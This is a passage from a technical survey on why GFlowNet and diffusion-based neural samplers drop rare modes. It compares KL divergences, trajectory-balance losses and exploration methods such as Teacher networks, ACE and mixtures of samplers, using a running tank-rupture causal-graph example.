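Since ln Z, the logarithm of the total reward, does not depend on the network, training can leave it out and minimise the remaining sum. But leaving it out hides the fact that a sampler has dropped K. In the tank example, the lowest possible value of the remaining sum is −ln 100, or −4.605, and a sampler that has dropped K reaches −ln 99, or −4.595. An engineer who does not know that the rewards add up to 100 cannot tell from −4.595 that a lower value was possible.

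*Fixed-Point Neural Samplers on Discrete Spaces* (He, Blessing and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the same formula applies to a much larger loss of probability. The target was the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, with 625 sites that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. At low temperature it has two mirror-image modes, mostly up and mostly down, each with half the probability. In every run, two existing samplers, MDNS and PDNS, produced only one of the modes, and their estimates of ln Z were wrong by 0.693, which is −ln(1 − 0.5), the predicted penalty for losing half the probability. The error was obvious because a reference value for ln Z was available. Without K, the error would be 0.01.

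### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

A network has limited capacity, so it may be unable to cover every mode. *CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper about video generators, works out which mode minimises the reverse KL in the simplest case, where the target is a mixture of non-overlapping components with weights $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ and the sampler can reproduce only one of them. Reproducing component j perfectly gives a reverse KL of $-\ln \pi_j$, which is smallest for the heaviest component. In the tank example, the reverse KL is 0.01 nats if the sampler covers only the rival and 4.6 nats if it covers only K.

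Any misfit within the chosen component adds to this figure. A network should therefore drop K whenever covering it would worsen the fit to the rest of the posterior by more than about 0.01 nats. Preferring to fit some modes well rather than cover all of them is called mode-seeking.

The forward KL instead favours covering both components, because missing either one would make the divergence infinite. The best sampler therefore spreads its probability over both, even if it must also put some in the gap between them, a behaviour called mass-covering. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) reports both behaviours on a 128 by 128 grid with four regions of high reward near the corners. Samplers trained with the forward KL found the four regions sooner, but then got stuck with an uneven pattern inside regions that should have been flat. Those trained with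 the reverse KL could reach a low loss without finding all four. Trajectory balance did best in this test, finding every region and modelling them accurately.

### Why trajectory balance can behave like reverse KL

When a training path ends at K, trajectory balance heavily penalises an underestimate of K's probability, because its loss squares the logarithmic error on each path. Suppose the network's probability for K has fallen to 0.000001, so that each of K's two routes has a ten-thousandth of its correct probability. The logarithm of that ratio is −9.2, so a single training path ending at K would produce a squared error of about 85.

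But a network training on its own draws would produce such a path only once in a million attempts, so K's expected contribution to the loss is 85 × 0.000001, or less than 0.0001. If the network's probability for K fell to 10⁻¹⁰, the squared error would rise to about 340, but the expected contribution would drop to 0.00000003. The omission therefore adds less to the average loss as it gets worse.

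The learned constant Z makes this harder to see. If the network builds the rival almost every time, Z can settle at 99. Trajectory balance then holds on the rival's path, because Z times the path's probability (99 × 1) equals the rival's reward, so nearly every path that training visits has a loss of zero.

Whitammer and colleagues prove that this resemblance to the reverse KL is exact in one respect. For a path τ that ends at x, let $c(\tau)$ be the logarithm of the ratio inside the loss:

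$$c(\tau)=\ln\frac{Z\,P_F(\tau)}{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}$$

$P_F(\tau)$ is the probability of the path forwards and $P_B(\tau \mid x)$ its probability backwards from x. The gradient of $c^2$ with respect to the forward policy's parameters θ is $2c\,\nabla_\theta \ln P_F(\tau)$. Averaging this over paths that the network itself produces gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_F}\big[\nabla_\theta\, c(\tau)^2\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_F}\big[c(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\ln P_F(\tau)\big]=2\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_F\,\|\,P_B)$$

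In the last term, $P_B$ is the distribution over whole paths obtained by drawing x from the posterior and taking it apart with the backward policy. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \ln P_F$ is zero, which gives the final equality. For the same reason, Z disappears from the average gradient, although a good estimate of Z makes individual gradients less noisy. *Trajectory balance* (2022), which introduced the loss, had already derived a version of this result for a fixed backward policy.

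The equality holds only on-policy, when the training paths come from the network itself. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on learning causal graphs, explains that when another policy supplies the paths, the reverse KL needs a correction factor for each one, which is its probability under the network divided by its probability under the other policy. These factors can make the gradient very noisy. Trajectory balance doesn't need them, so the network can train directly on a path to K that it would almost never sample.

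Whitammer and colleagues measured how much this matters for posteriors over causal graphs with at most five variables, small enough to compute the exact posterior. There are about 29,000 graphs with five variables, and each dataset contained 100 observations, few enough to leave many competing explanations. They compared each sampler with the true posterior using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence was 0.277 for on-policy trajectory balance and 0.306 for on-policy reverse KL, nearly the same, as the theorem suggests. It was 0.0005 for off-policy trajectory balance. Off-policy reverse KL did worst, at 0.656, probably because of the noisy correction factors. Changing only the source of the training paths therefore reduced the divergence for trajectory balance by a factor of about 500.

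Whether the loss penalises a dropped hypothesis depends on where the training paths come from. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) proves that losses of this kind have the true target as their minimiser as long as the training distribution gives some probability to everything the target does. If no training path leads to K, the loss is the same whatever probability the network gives K's reward. The next section covers ways to find paths that lead to K.

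### Losses that penalise understatement more heavily

A different response is to replace the square. Hu and colleagues let t be the logarithm of the correct flow along a path divided by the network's flow, so t is positive when the network understates the path, and they apply various functions g(t) to it. They prove that each suitable function corresponds on-policy to a particular divergence. The usual choice, $t^2/2$, gives the reverse KL. A function they call Linex(1) gives the forward KL:

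$$g(t)=e^{t}-t-1$$

When the network gives K a probability of 0.000001, t is 9.2. The squared loss, with its factor of a half, is 42, while Linex(1) is nearly 10,000. Multiplying each loss by the network's probability of drawing K gives about 0.00004 and 0.01.

The average pull on K's probability differs even more. It is the slope of g multiplied by the frequency of K. For the squared loss, this is q × t, or about 0.000009, and it vanishes as K becomes rarer. For Linex(1), it is

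$$q\,(e^t-1)=p-q$$

which stays close to 0.01 however small q becomes. The average pull is therefore about a thousand times stronger at this point. But nearly all of it arrives in the one draw in a million that reaches K. A training run of 100,000 draws has a 90 percent chance of never reaching it, in which case the heavier penalty has no effect. If K does turn up, its gradient can be thousands of times larger than usual and may destabilise the network.

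Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that the choice of loss affects coverage. In one task, the network built strings of 120 bits, and the reward was highest at 60 target strings. Trajectory balance found all 60 in one run out of five with the squared loss, and in all five runs with Linex(1). It also found them in all five with Linex(1/2), a milder version that corresponds to the Hellinger distance, which lies between the two KL divergences. But among runs that had not collapsed, the rank correlation between the network's probabilities and the true rewards was lower with Linex(1) (0.74) than with the squared loss (0.81).

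The results are weaker evidence about a hypothesis like K, because all 60 targets had the same reward and a mode counted as found if the network ever produced a string within 30 bits of it. A network could pass this test without giving the mode its correct probability. The advantage also varied with the training method. Under detailed balance, a GFlowNet loss that compares single steps instead of whole paths, networks trained with the squared loss found all the modes in all five runs.

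Fawkes and Hartford obtained similar results with losses derived from the forward KL and the Hellinger distance, which found more modes than standard trajectory balance on a grid. Their mass-covering losses also gave more varied outputs when used to train molecule generators and language models. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) directly minimised four divergences, including the forward and reverse KL, and used techniques to reduce gradient noise. That noise can be severe. When Whitammer and colleagues used the forward KL off-policy on a molecule task, no setting gave an average correlation above 0.1 between the logarithms of the sampler's probabilities and the rewards.

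### Adding noise and reweighting old samples

When hypotheses have continuous parameters, training can also compare blurred versions of the two distributions. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence*, add the same Gaussian noise to the sampler's output and to the target, compute the reverse KL between the results, and sum over several noise levels:

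$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{KL}(q * k_t\,\|\,p * k_t)$$

Here $q * k_t$ is $q$ blurred by noise of level $t$, and $w_t$ is the weight of that level. Strong noise merges distant modes into one broad peak, which guides the sampler towards modes it has not covered, while weak noise preserves the detail. He and colleagues show this by fitting a single bell curve to two narrow, equally likely peaks at −3 and 3. The best fit covers one peak at low noise and spans both at high noise.

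Blurring does not, however, increase the penalty for dropping K. The data processing inequality implies that adding the same noise to two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them. If the weights sum to one, the penalty is still at most 0.01 nats. But noise may give training a gradient towards K where there was none. The method also relies on Gaussian noise, which has no direct equivalent for causal graphs.

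In *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim to minimise the forward KL itself. They train a diffusion sampler, which starts from random noise and moves it towards the target in small steps. Minimising the forward KL would require noised draws from the target. Instead, they store the sampler's past output in a buffer, add noise to it, and weight each noised sample by the ratio of the target's density to the buffer's, so samples from regions that the buffer under-represents count for more.

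This method outperformed earlier samplers on mixtures of up to 120 Gaussians in two dimensions and on systems of up to 55 interacting particles. But the weights can only magnify samples that are in the noised buffer, so they can't help if the sampler has never been near K and the noise doesn't carry any sample there. A sample that does land near K may have such a large weight that it dominates the batch. This raises the variance of the weights, and Wang and colleagues' bound on the bias of their loss grows with that variance and shrinks as the batch gets larger.

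### Samplers collapse without the target's gradient

A penalty for dropping modes is of little use if training is unstable. *No Trick, No Treat* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that most successful samplers for continuous targets depend on something outside the objective, the gradient of the target's log density, which is built into their networks and points towards higher probability. Early in training, such a sampler behaves much like Langevin dynamics, a Markov chain method that takes random steps with a drift along this gradient. The researchers removed the gradient from the networks and trained samplers on a mixture of 40 Gaussians.

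The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy for one type of diffusion sampler. This distance between two sets of samples is close to zero when they match well. The log-variance loss is related to trajectory balance and estimates Z from each batch.

| Objective | With gradient | Without gradient | Without gradient, started near the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.074 | 1.497 | 0.333 |
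| Log-variance | 0.064 | 1.938 | 0.014 |
| Trajectory balance | 0.054 | 4.413 | 0.015 |

Samplers trained with each of the three objectives collapsed when the network was not given the gradient of the log density. The untrained samplers already covered all 40 modes, so training drove them away from modes they had been visiting. Giving the network the value of the log density instead did not help.

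For the last column, He and colleagues first trained a sampler with the gradient, then copied its behaviour into a network without the gradient. The copy scored 0.121. Further training with trajectory balance or the log-variance loss improved it, whereas the reverse KL made it worse. In a second type of sampler, the copy scored 0.079, and further training changed this to 1.827 with the reverse KL, 0.036 with log-variance and 0.130 with trajectory balance. Objectives whose average gradients agree on-policy can thus behave very differently. One possible reason is noise in the gradient estimates. *Trajectory balance* shows that, near the optimum, the estimate from the trajectory balance objective has lower variance than the usual reverse KL estimate. A guardrail that has found K can therefore lose it again in later training.

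He and colleagues also compared these samplers with an older method, parallel tempering, in which several Markov chains explore flattened versions of the target and exchange positions. They then fitted a diffusion model to the resulting samples. Almost all the neural samplers needed several orders of magnitude more evaluations of the target than this approach did. Fitting a model to samples also makes a forward KL objective practical, because the chains supply approximate draws from the posterior, but the objective can penalise the model for dropping K only if the chains have visited K.

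### Fixed-point samplers

Causal graphs have no gradient, because an arrow is either present or absent. DIG-IN, the fixed-point sampler of He, Blessing and colleagues, instead takes a complete object, changes one part at a time, and computes how probable each option would be with everything else held fixed. The network then learns to predict these probabilities, which the paper calls Gibbs labels.

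In the tank example, the rival differs from K by one arrow, pressure → rupture. The label for that arrow would be 0.99 for absent and 0.01 for present, so a sampler that produced only the rival would still receive direct evidence of K's share. If K were a dozen arrows away and all the graphs in between explained the data badly, the labels around the rival would provide no evidence of K.

In each training round, DIG-IN draws objects from the current sampler, labels them, and weights each one by its reward divided by the sampler's probability of drawing it. It raises these weights to a power ν between 0 and 1, choosing ν so that a few objects do not dominate. If the sampler made K 10,000 times too rare, a draw of K would count 10,000 times as much as a correctly represented object at ν = 1, but only 100 times as much at ν = 0.5.

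He and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to the target under idealised conditions. The proof covers any constant ν if the network always fills in the parts in the same order. If the order varies, the proof requires 2D(1 − ν) < 1, where D is the number of parts, so ν must exceed 0.9992 for the 625-site magnet. The proof also assumes exact sampling and fitting, so every object, however rare, counts at its true frequency. It therefore doesn't cover a real batch that happens not to contain K.

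On the magnet, DIG-IN recovered both modes, with an error of 0.00075 in ln Z, while MDNS and PDNS had found only one. In a similar model with three equally likely modes, DIG-IN found all three and MDNS found only one. He and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the modes' shares and the correct ones, and obtained 0.014 in both models. This error is very small for modes that hold a half or a third of the probability. But a sampler that lost K completely would score 0.01, so a score of 0.014 doesn't rule out a missing K.

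The *Bridge Matching Sampler* of Blessing, Richter and colleagues (2026) is a fixed-point method for continuous targets. Each round computes an improved sampler and then moves only part of the way towards it:

$$u_{i+1}=\alpha\,\Phi(u_i)+(1-\alpha)\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the rule that steers the sampler in round i, $\Phi(u_i)$ is the proposed improvement, and α is the size of the move. Moving only part of the way to the proposal, called damping, keeps one bad batch from changing the sampler too much. For alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with several stable shapes, moving one eleventh of the way reduced the error in the distribution of shapes from 0.311 to 0.068. Without damping, training on a larger molecule diverged. Blessing and colleagues conjecture that their sampler covers modes well because its fixed point is linked to a forward KL, but they have not proved that the rounds converge.

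When modes are far apart, methods that learn only from the target's gradient also get almost no information about how much probability each mode should have, as Blessing and colleagues acknowledge. If a mode's density is $w f(x)$, where w is its weight, the logarithm is $\ln w + \ln f(x)$, and its gradient does not contain w. Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths*, show in experiments that learned samplers can give isolated modes the wrong weights. They correct this with an accept-or-reject step that uses the target density itself. A guardrail that uses rewards instead of counting draws can tolerate some of this error, but only if K appears at least once.

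### Raising the reward to a power

The sampler can also drop K because the engineer has changed the training target. In molecule design, researchers often train the sampler on the reward raised to a power, $R^\beta$, as Whitammer et al. and Hu et al. do in their experiments. A power above 1 concentrates the sampler on the best candidates, which is useful when searching for a drug.

A sampler for a posterior should use β = 1. In the tank example, the rewards are 99 and 1, and squaring them gives 9,801 and 1. K's share falls from 0.01 to

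$$\frac{1^2}{99^2+1^2}=\frac{1}{9{,}802}\approx 0.0001$$

At β = 4, the target probability of K is about one in 96 million. A sampler that reproduced this target perfectly would have zero loss and almost never draw K. Changing the divergence would not help, because the target is wrong.

A power below 1 has the opposite effect on two single hypotheses. With β = 0.5, K's share rises to about 9 percent. But the effect on a whole mode also depends on how its probability is spread. Suppose the rival is a cluster of 9,900 similar hypotheses, each with reward 0.01, still totalling 99. At β = 0.5, each reward becomes 0.1 and the total becomes 990, so K's share falls to 0.1 percent. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem for continuous targets. If two modes have equal weight but different widths, flattening the target makes the narrower mode's share shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions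 grows. Adding noise, by contrast, preserves the weights of the modes.

Multiplying the reward by the predicted harm is a more direct way to make K matter to the objective. This gives the harm-weighted target from the previous section, where K holds 98.9 percent of the probability. A sampler that lost K would then have a reverse KL of 4.5 nats instead of 0.01. The larger penalty would favour keeping K, but a network training on its own samples would still have to sample K before the penalty could affect its training.

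## Making training explore far enough to find rare hypotheses

A network can learn the right probability for a rare hypothesis only if that hypothesis comes up at least occasionally in training, and a network that trains on its own samples may never generate it. Exploration methods give the network other hypotheses to train on. In experiments, they often find many times more modes than plain training, but they work best on modes that are close to known ones or follow the same pattern, so they may still miss a catastrophic hypothesis that is far from the known modes and doesn't follow their pattern.

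### How a hypothesis gets out of reach

Training enforces trajectory balance only on the paths it visits. Younis and colleagues call the objects that a network can realistically build its (ε, T)-reachable set:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\epsilon,T}(s_0)=\big\{x:\Pr[\,s_0\to x \text{ in at most } T \text{ steps}\,]\ge\epsilon\big\}$$

Here $s_0$ is the empty graph, T is the maximum number of steps, and ε is the smallest probability that gives a fair chance of a visit within the training budget. The set changes as the network trains.

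Suppose only one path leads to a catastrophic hypothesis, and the network takes six of its steps with probability 0.1 each and the others almost certainly. The probability of the whole path is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so the network needs about a million draws on average to build the hypothesis once. A batch of 1,024 draws contains it about 0.1 percent of the time. Doubling the batch doubles that chance, but the average number of draws needed stays the same. A seventh step with probability 0.1 would cancel out a tenfold increase in batch size. If training on other hypotheses halves each of the six probabilities, the average rises to 64 million draws.

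Even a perfect network would have this problem with very rare hypotheses. It would sample a hypothesis with posterior probability 10⁻⁹ about once in a billion draws, so training only on its own draws would almost never test whether that probability was still right. Training therefore needs another source of such hypotheses.

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) demonstrates the failure on a chain of 100 states. At each state the network either advances or stops. Stopping at either end earns a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere in between earns 1. An untrained network that advances half the time reaches the far end with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Training then makes it stop at the start more often, because it finds a large reward there first. Plain trajectory balance found the far end only after about 190,000 paths,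 and standard remedies such as random noise were not enough. Discovery would presumably have taken much longer without the small rewards in between, which make it worthwhile to keep advancing. The network has no such rewards if every hypothesis between the rival and K explains the data badly.

Late discoveries also happen in very small spaces. *GFlowState* (Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for visualising GFlowNet training, describes a run of 10,000 iterations on a 20 by 20 grid with a mode near each corner. The network sampled only the mode nearest its starting point until about iteration 4,500, when it found the opposite corner. It found the other two modes after about 5,000 iterations. The researcher who examined the run said that such sudden discoveries are common. If training had stopped at iteration 4,000, the sampler would have covered only one of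 the four modes. Holeczek and colleagues treat a long period without new high-reward objects as a possible sign of collapse, but a sampler that had already found all of them would also stop finding new ones.

### Can a network guess modes it has never seen?

A network uses the same parameters for every partial graph, so training on one hypothesis also changes the probabilities of others. If the modes share a pattern, the network may assign probability to modes it has never built.

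Malek and colleagues provide good evidence that this can happen. They trained samplers to write balanced brackets as strings of zeros and ones, with 0 for opening and 1 for closing. About 1.3 trillion such strings have length 48, far more than training could visit. With the help of a second network, described below, the sampler gave the valid strings a total probability within about 0.05 of the correct value. A test of 16,000 draws contained about 7,550 different valid strings, so the sampler must have learned something close to the rule. Plain trajectory balance produced only 54. Generalisation therefore helped little until exploration had supplied enough examples.

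Younis and colleagues tested a similar idea on ten-dimensional grids with 16 positions per dimension. On one grid, the modes followed a parity rule that a network could in principle infer from a few examples, and some groups of networks found about 90 million modes. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because in the simplest version of the rule one cell in 16 is a mode. Another grid had 1,023 isolated modes among about 1.1 trillion cells. Its pattern was even simpler, with every coordinate of a mode either 1 or 14, but most methods struggled, which Younis and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reaching any mode at all.

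The network can sample a catastrophic hypothesis more easily if the hypothesis repeats a feature that explains the data elsewhere. If a plant has ten tanks and the well-supported graphs all include an arrow from pressure to rupture for nine of them, the network will probably sample graphs with the same arrow for the tenth.

It is much harder to guess a hypothesis whose parts improve the fit only in combination. Suppose a tank ruptures when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. The position of one valve alone then doesn't help predict a rupture. A graph with an arrow from only one valve explains the ruptures no better than the rival does, and it has a lower prior because it is more complicated. A network that has built many such graphs learns that adding either arrow lowers the reward. It may generalise this to the graph with both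 arrows, which makes it less likely to draw the true explanation.

### Noise, replay and local search

The simplest remedy is to mix random steps into the network's choices. If a tenth of the steps are random and 20 arrows are permitted, every arrow has a probability of at least 0.005. If a hypothesis is one arrow away from a graph that the network often builds, training will try that arrow, on average, at least once in every 200 visits to the graph. But if reaching the hypothesis takes six particular arrows in a row, random steps guarantee a probability of only 0.005⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

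Thompson sampling varies the paths more purposefully. It keeps several versions of the policy and picks one at random to build each path. The versions tend to disagree where they have had little training, so the paths vary most there. Younis and colleagues group it with other methods that explore around a single learned sampler, whose biases limit what these methods can reach.

A replay buffer stores finished objects and trains on them again. Since trajectory balance works off-policy, the buffer needs to store only the object, and the backward policy can take it apart to recover a path. This helps keep a network from losing a hypothesis it has already found, but something else has to find K before the buffer can store it.

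Local search starts from a finished object, undoes some of its steps and rebuilds it differently. It either keeps the new version if it scores better, or accepts it with a probability that depends on the two scores. In the tank example, adding one arrow to the rival gives K. If K were a dozen arrows away, the search would have to rebuild most of the graph and would have little advantage over starting from scratch.

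*Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these remedies on grids designed to mislead a sampler. The best cells have a reward of about 2 and lie behind walls where the reward is almost zero, while a region in the middle with a reward of 0.1 tends to trap the network. The table shows the average number of best cells found over five runs. The novelty bonus gives extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and the next subsection describes the Teacher method.

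| Source of training paths | 256 × 256 grid (about 2,500 modes) | 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 grid (1,296 modes) |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own draws | 734 | 17 |
| Own draws with noise | 673 | 24 |
| Novelty bonus | 1,045 | 25 |
| Replay, high rewards first | 2,165 | 120 |
| Replay, high losses first | 2,055 | 47 |
| Teacher | 2,453 | 247 |

Noise made little difference. Replay helped a great deal but sometimes made the sampler less accurate. On a smaller 128-by-128 grid, replay that prioritized high-reward samples found all 676 modes in every run, but it doubled the distance between the sampler's distribution and the target. This distortion matters mainly for a guardrail that counts the sampler's draws instead of using rewards.

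### Explorers guided by the main sampler's loss

The Teacher is a second GFlowNet that proposes training objects for the main one, the Student. It aims to draw objects on which the Student has a high loss. Let δ be the Student's logarithmic error on a path, taken as positive when the Student understates the path. The Teacher's reward is:

$$\log R_{\text{Teacher}}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log(\epsilon+w\,\delta^2)\big]+\alpha\log R(x)$$

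The average is over the paths that lead to x, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight w is 20 when the Student gives a path too little probability and 1 when it gives it too much, so the Teacher concentrates on modes the Student has missed. The last term steers the Teacher away from objects with a negligible reward, but a large α would also steer it away from rare hypotheses.

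In the tank example, a Student that draws K once in a million attempts has a squared error of about 85 on each of K's paths. With w = 20, this becomes about 1,700, while the error on the rival is close to zero. A perfectly trained Teacher would therefore draw K almost every time.

Malek and colleagues use a simpler reward for their helper network, which is the main reward plus a multiple of the main network's loss:

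$$R_{\text{aux}}=R+\lambda\mathcal{L}$$

With λ = 1, K would score 1 + 85 = 86 and the rival 99 + 0 = 99, so the helper would draw K about 46 percent of the time. On two-dimensional grids, this version had a slightly smaller average error than the Teacher, but the differences were within the variation between runs. Malek and colleagues also found the Teacher sensitive to its settings, and changing them on larger grids often caused numerical failures.

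Both calculations assume that the Teacher already has an accurate estimate of the Student's loss on K. Computing that loss requires building K and scoring it against the data, because the loss depends on R(K). If neither network has sampled a region, the Teacher has no losses from it to learn from and must extrapolate from other regions. Kim and colleagues argue that this extrapolation is an advantage over replay, which can only repeat what it has stored. But it still relies on patterns shared between regions. In the two-valve example, the Student may have learned every single-valve graph well. Its losses on those graphs would then be low and would not lead the Teacher to the graph with both arrows.

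The experiments suggest that loss-guided exploration works well when such patterns exist. On the four-dimensional grid in the table, the Teacher found nearly 15 times as many modes as plain training, though only a fifth of the total. The distance from the target barely changed, from 1.635 to 1.634 in the same scaled units. The Student evidently visited many new modes without giving them much of the probability they should have.

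On a mixture of 25 Gaussians in two dimensions, the Teacher cut the squared distance between the sampler's draws and true samples from 4.64 to 0.86, and high-loss replay cut it to 1.87. The best achievable value was about 0.33. Sequential Monte Carlo, an older method that needs no trained network, also scored 0.86. On a 32-dimensional problem, the Teacher was clearly better, scoring 5.46 against 8.28 for Sequential Monte Carlo.

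Malek and colleagues' helper had its largest gains on the bracket strings, especially the longer ones. But at length 24, plain trajectory balance produced 15,309 different valid strings, about twice as many as with the helper. Malek and colleagues also compared their helper with one that received a novelty bonus. The two performed about equally well on grids, but on bracket strings of length 48 the novelty-guided version found only 35 valid strings. This is probably because a novelty bonus rewards visits to the many strings that are new to the network but that it already handles correctly, with low loss.

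The test closest to a guardrail's task used causal graphs with 5 to 13 variables. Malek and colleagues generated data from a known graph and measured how well each sampler's draws predicted that graph's arrows, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 13 variables, plain training scored 0.56 and the loss-guided version 0.57. The helper had a higher average than plain training at every size from nine variables upwards, which they regard as a clear advantage, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Even a perfect posterior sampler might score below 1, since different graphs can fit the same data equally well, but scores only slightly above chance give little confidence that a sampler would find a rare graph.

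### Explorers that avoid covered regions

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, argue that helpers guided by loss or novelty can spend too much time on regions that the main network already handles well. Their alternative, Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), makes those regions off limits to the explorer. If the main network draws x with probability p(x) and estimates the total reward as Z, the reward it implicitly assigns to x is Z p(x). ACE considers x covered when:

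$$Z\,p(x)\ge\alpha R(x)$$

The explorer trains to sample uncovered objects in proportion to $R(x)^\beta$ and to give covered ones zero probability. Its loss for a path τ that ends at x is:

$$\left(\log\left[\frac{Z'P_F'(\tau)}{R(x)^\beta P_B'(\tau\mid x)}+\mathbb{1}(x\text{ is covered})\right]\right)^2$$

The primes mark the explorer's own quantities. For an uncovered object, the loss is ordinary trajectory balance with a modified reward. For a covered object, the extra 1 makes the loss positive unless the explorer's probability for the path is zero.

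Suppose in the tank example Z has settled at 99 and the main network draws K once in a million attempts. With α = 0.2, as in several of the experiments, the rival is covered because 99 is more than 0.2 × 99. K is uncovered because 99 × 0.000001 is far below 0.2 × 1, so an ideal explorer would draw only K. But with this threshold, a hypothesis counts as covered even when the main network draws it nearly five times too rarely.

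The main network trains on its own paths with weight Z/(Z + Z′) and on the explorer's paths with the remaining weight. When the explorer has found K and β is 1, Z′ is 1, so K's paths receive 1 percent of the weight, 10,000 times their share in the network's own draws. However, the explorer's weight shrinks with the missing mass. A hypothesis with posterior 10⁻⁹ would receive only about a billionth of the total weight, so an engineer who cares about very rare hypotheses should set a minimum for the explorer's share.

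Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that if both networks have collapsed onto the same region and α is below 1, the explorer's average gradient increases the total probability of everything outside that region. The explorer therefore moves away even when the loss inside the region is zero, which addresses a weakness of loss-guided search. But the gradient gives no information about which outside objects have a high reward. It also mainly increases the probability of the outside objects the explorer is already most likely to build, so it may reach the easiest ones first rather than the most important.

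When Dall'Antonia and colleagues searched a space of about 10¹³ short peptides for ones that a classifier rated highly likely to kill microbes, ACE found about ten times as many as the other methods. It also fitted the target best on the grids they tested. In *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets*, a later paper that shares two researchers with the ACE paper, ACE did only about as well as plain training on one problem, a grid with two rings of high reward. The average total variation distance was 0.60 with ACE and 0.61 with plain training, and both varied greatly between runs.

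### Dividing the space between several samplers

Training more networks does not help much if they all find the same modes, as the three independent networks did in the ring experiment. Several methods therefore give each network a different part of the space to explore.

Boosted GFlowNets, a method from 2025, trains its networks one after another. Each new network is trained on the reward that the earlier ones have not covered, while the earlier ones stay fixed. To draw a sample, the method picks a network with probability proportional to that network's estimated total reward, then samples from it. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* points out that training time grows with the number of networks, because each must wait for the previous one to finish.

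Mixture of GFlowNets (MoG), the method of Younis and colleagues, trains the networks in parallel. A classifier assigns each object x to the networks in shares $f_k(x)$ that add up to one, and network k trains on the reward $R(x)f_k(x)$. If each network matches its own target exactly, with total reward $Z_k$, the mixture reproduces the full posterior:

$$\sum_k\frac{Z_k}{\sum_j Z_j}\cdot\frac{R(x)f_k(x)}{Z_k}=\frac{R(x)}{\sum_j Z_j}$$

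With two networks in the tank example, the classifier might assign the rival to the first and K to the second, giving them total rewards of 99 and 1. The mixture would take 1 percent of its draws from the second network, all of them K. A guardrail that scores hypotheses by their rewards could instead draw equally from both networks, so half of its draws would be K.

The classifier learns from objects that the networks have already built, so it can protect a rare mode once a network has found it but cannot locate an undiscovered one. An extended version, MoGX, also sends some paths to whichever network the classifier attributes them to, so a network can train on its own region before its own paths often reach it.

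One encouraging result comes from a trained mixture of four networks that Younis and colleagues examined on a grid with 1,024 modes, each with a target probability of about seven in a million. Each network covered a different, sparse subset of the modes, and together they covered the modes almost evenly. However, the modes formed a regular pattern near the corners of the grid, so the networks did not have to find an isolated mode outside the pattern.

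Younis and colleagues then compared communities of 2 to 64 networks on six kinds of grid. All communities had the same total budget of 262 million paths, so each network in a larger one got less training. On the parity grid and another grid with nested rules, independent networks found up to ten times fewer modes as the community grew, whereas MoGX maintained its coverage. On the grid with isolated modes, no method improved with more networks. Only an evolutionary method found every mode on that grid, and only with eight or fewer networks. It trains a single network on the best paths from a population of randomly mutated copies.

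The results were also modest on a plant-breeding task with 1,024 optimal combinations of genes. With 64 networks, MoGX found 39 percent of the optima, compared with 31 percent for independent networks and 20 percent for networks that shared all their updates. The optima had unequal rewards, so even a correct sampler would draw some of them less often. But the space contained only 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and the budget was enough to visit each one 250 times, so simple enumeration would have found every optimum with a small fraction of that budget.

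Most of the advantage of dividing the space disappeared when Younis and colleagues changed the training loss. With subtrajectory balance, which compares parts of paths, all four methods they tested were within 7 percent of one another on the parity grid with 64 networks. With detailed balance, MoGX did worse than the others on that grid at every community size. An engineer may therefore gain as much from trying another loss as from adding networks.

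*Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (HCG) identifies another way a division can fail, in which the networks split a mode they have already found and leave the rest of the space unexplored. HCG therefore ranks the networks and assigns each object to the highest-ranked one that covers it. The loss pushes lower-ranked networks away from that object, much as ACE pushes its explorer away from covered objects. The table gives the average total variation distance from the target over five runs on an 81 by 81 grid, with eight networks for HCG.

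| Method | Eight separate peaks | Two rings | Two crescents | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trajectory balance | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Explorer with novelty bonus | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| ACE | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| HCG | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The eight peaks were equally large, so plain training's score of 0.875 in every run means it found only one. HCG's score of 0.31 is about what a sampler would get by missing two or three peaks. HCG did more computation per training step, but it kept its lead on the peaks and rings when all methods had the same time and its networks ran in parallel. Its advantage was smaller or absent on the crescents and the spiral, where the reward forms connected shapes that a single network can follow.

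Better exploration did not always produce a better fit. On 128-bit strings with 1,024 modes, a two-network version of HCG found strings with more than three times the average reward of those found by plain training. But plain training with some random noise matched the target distribution slightly better, with a distance of 0.168 compared with 0.175 for the two-network version.

### Changing the weight of the forward and backward policies

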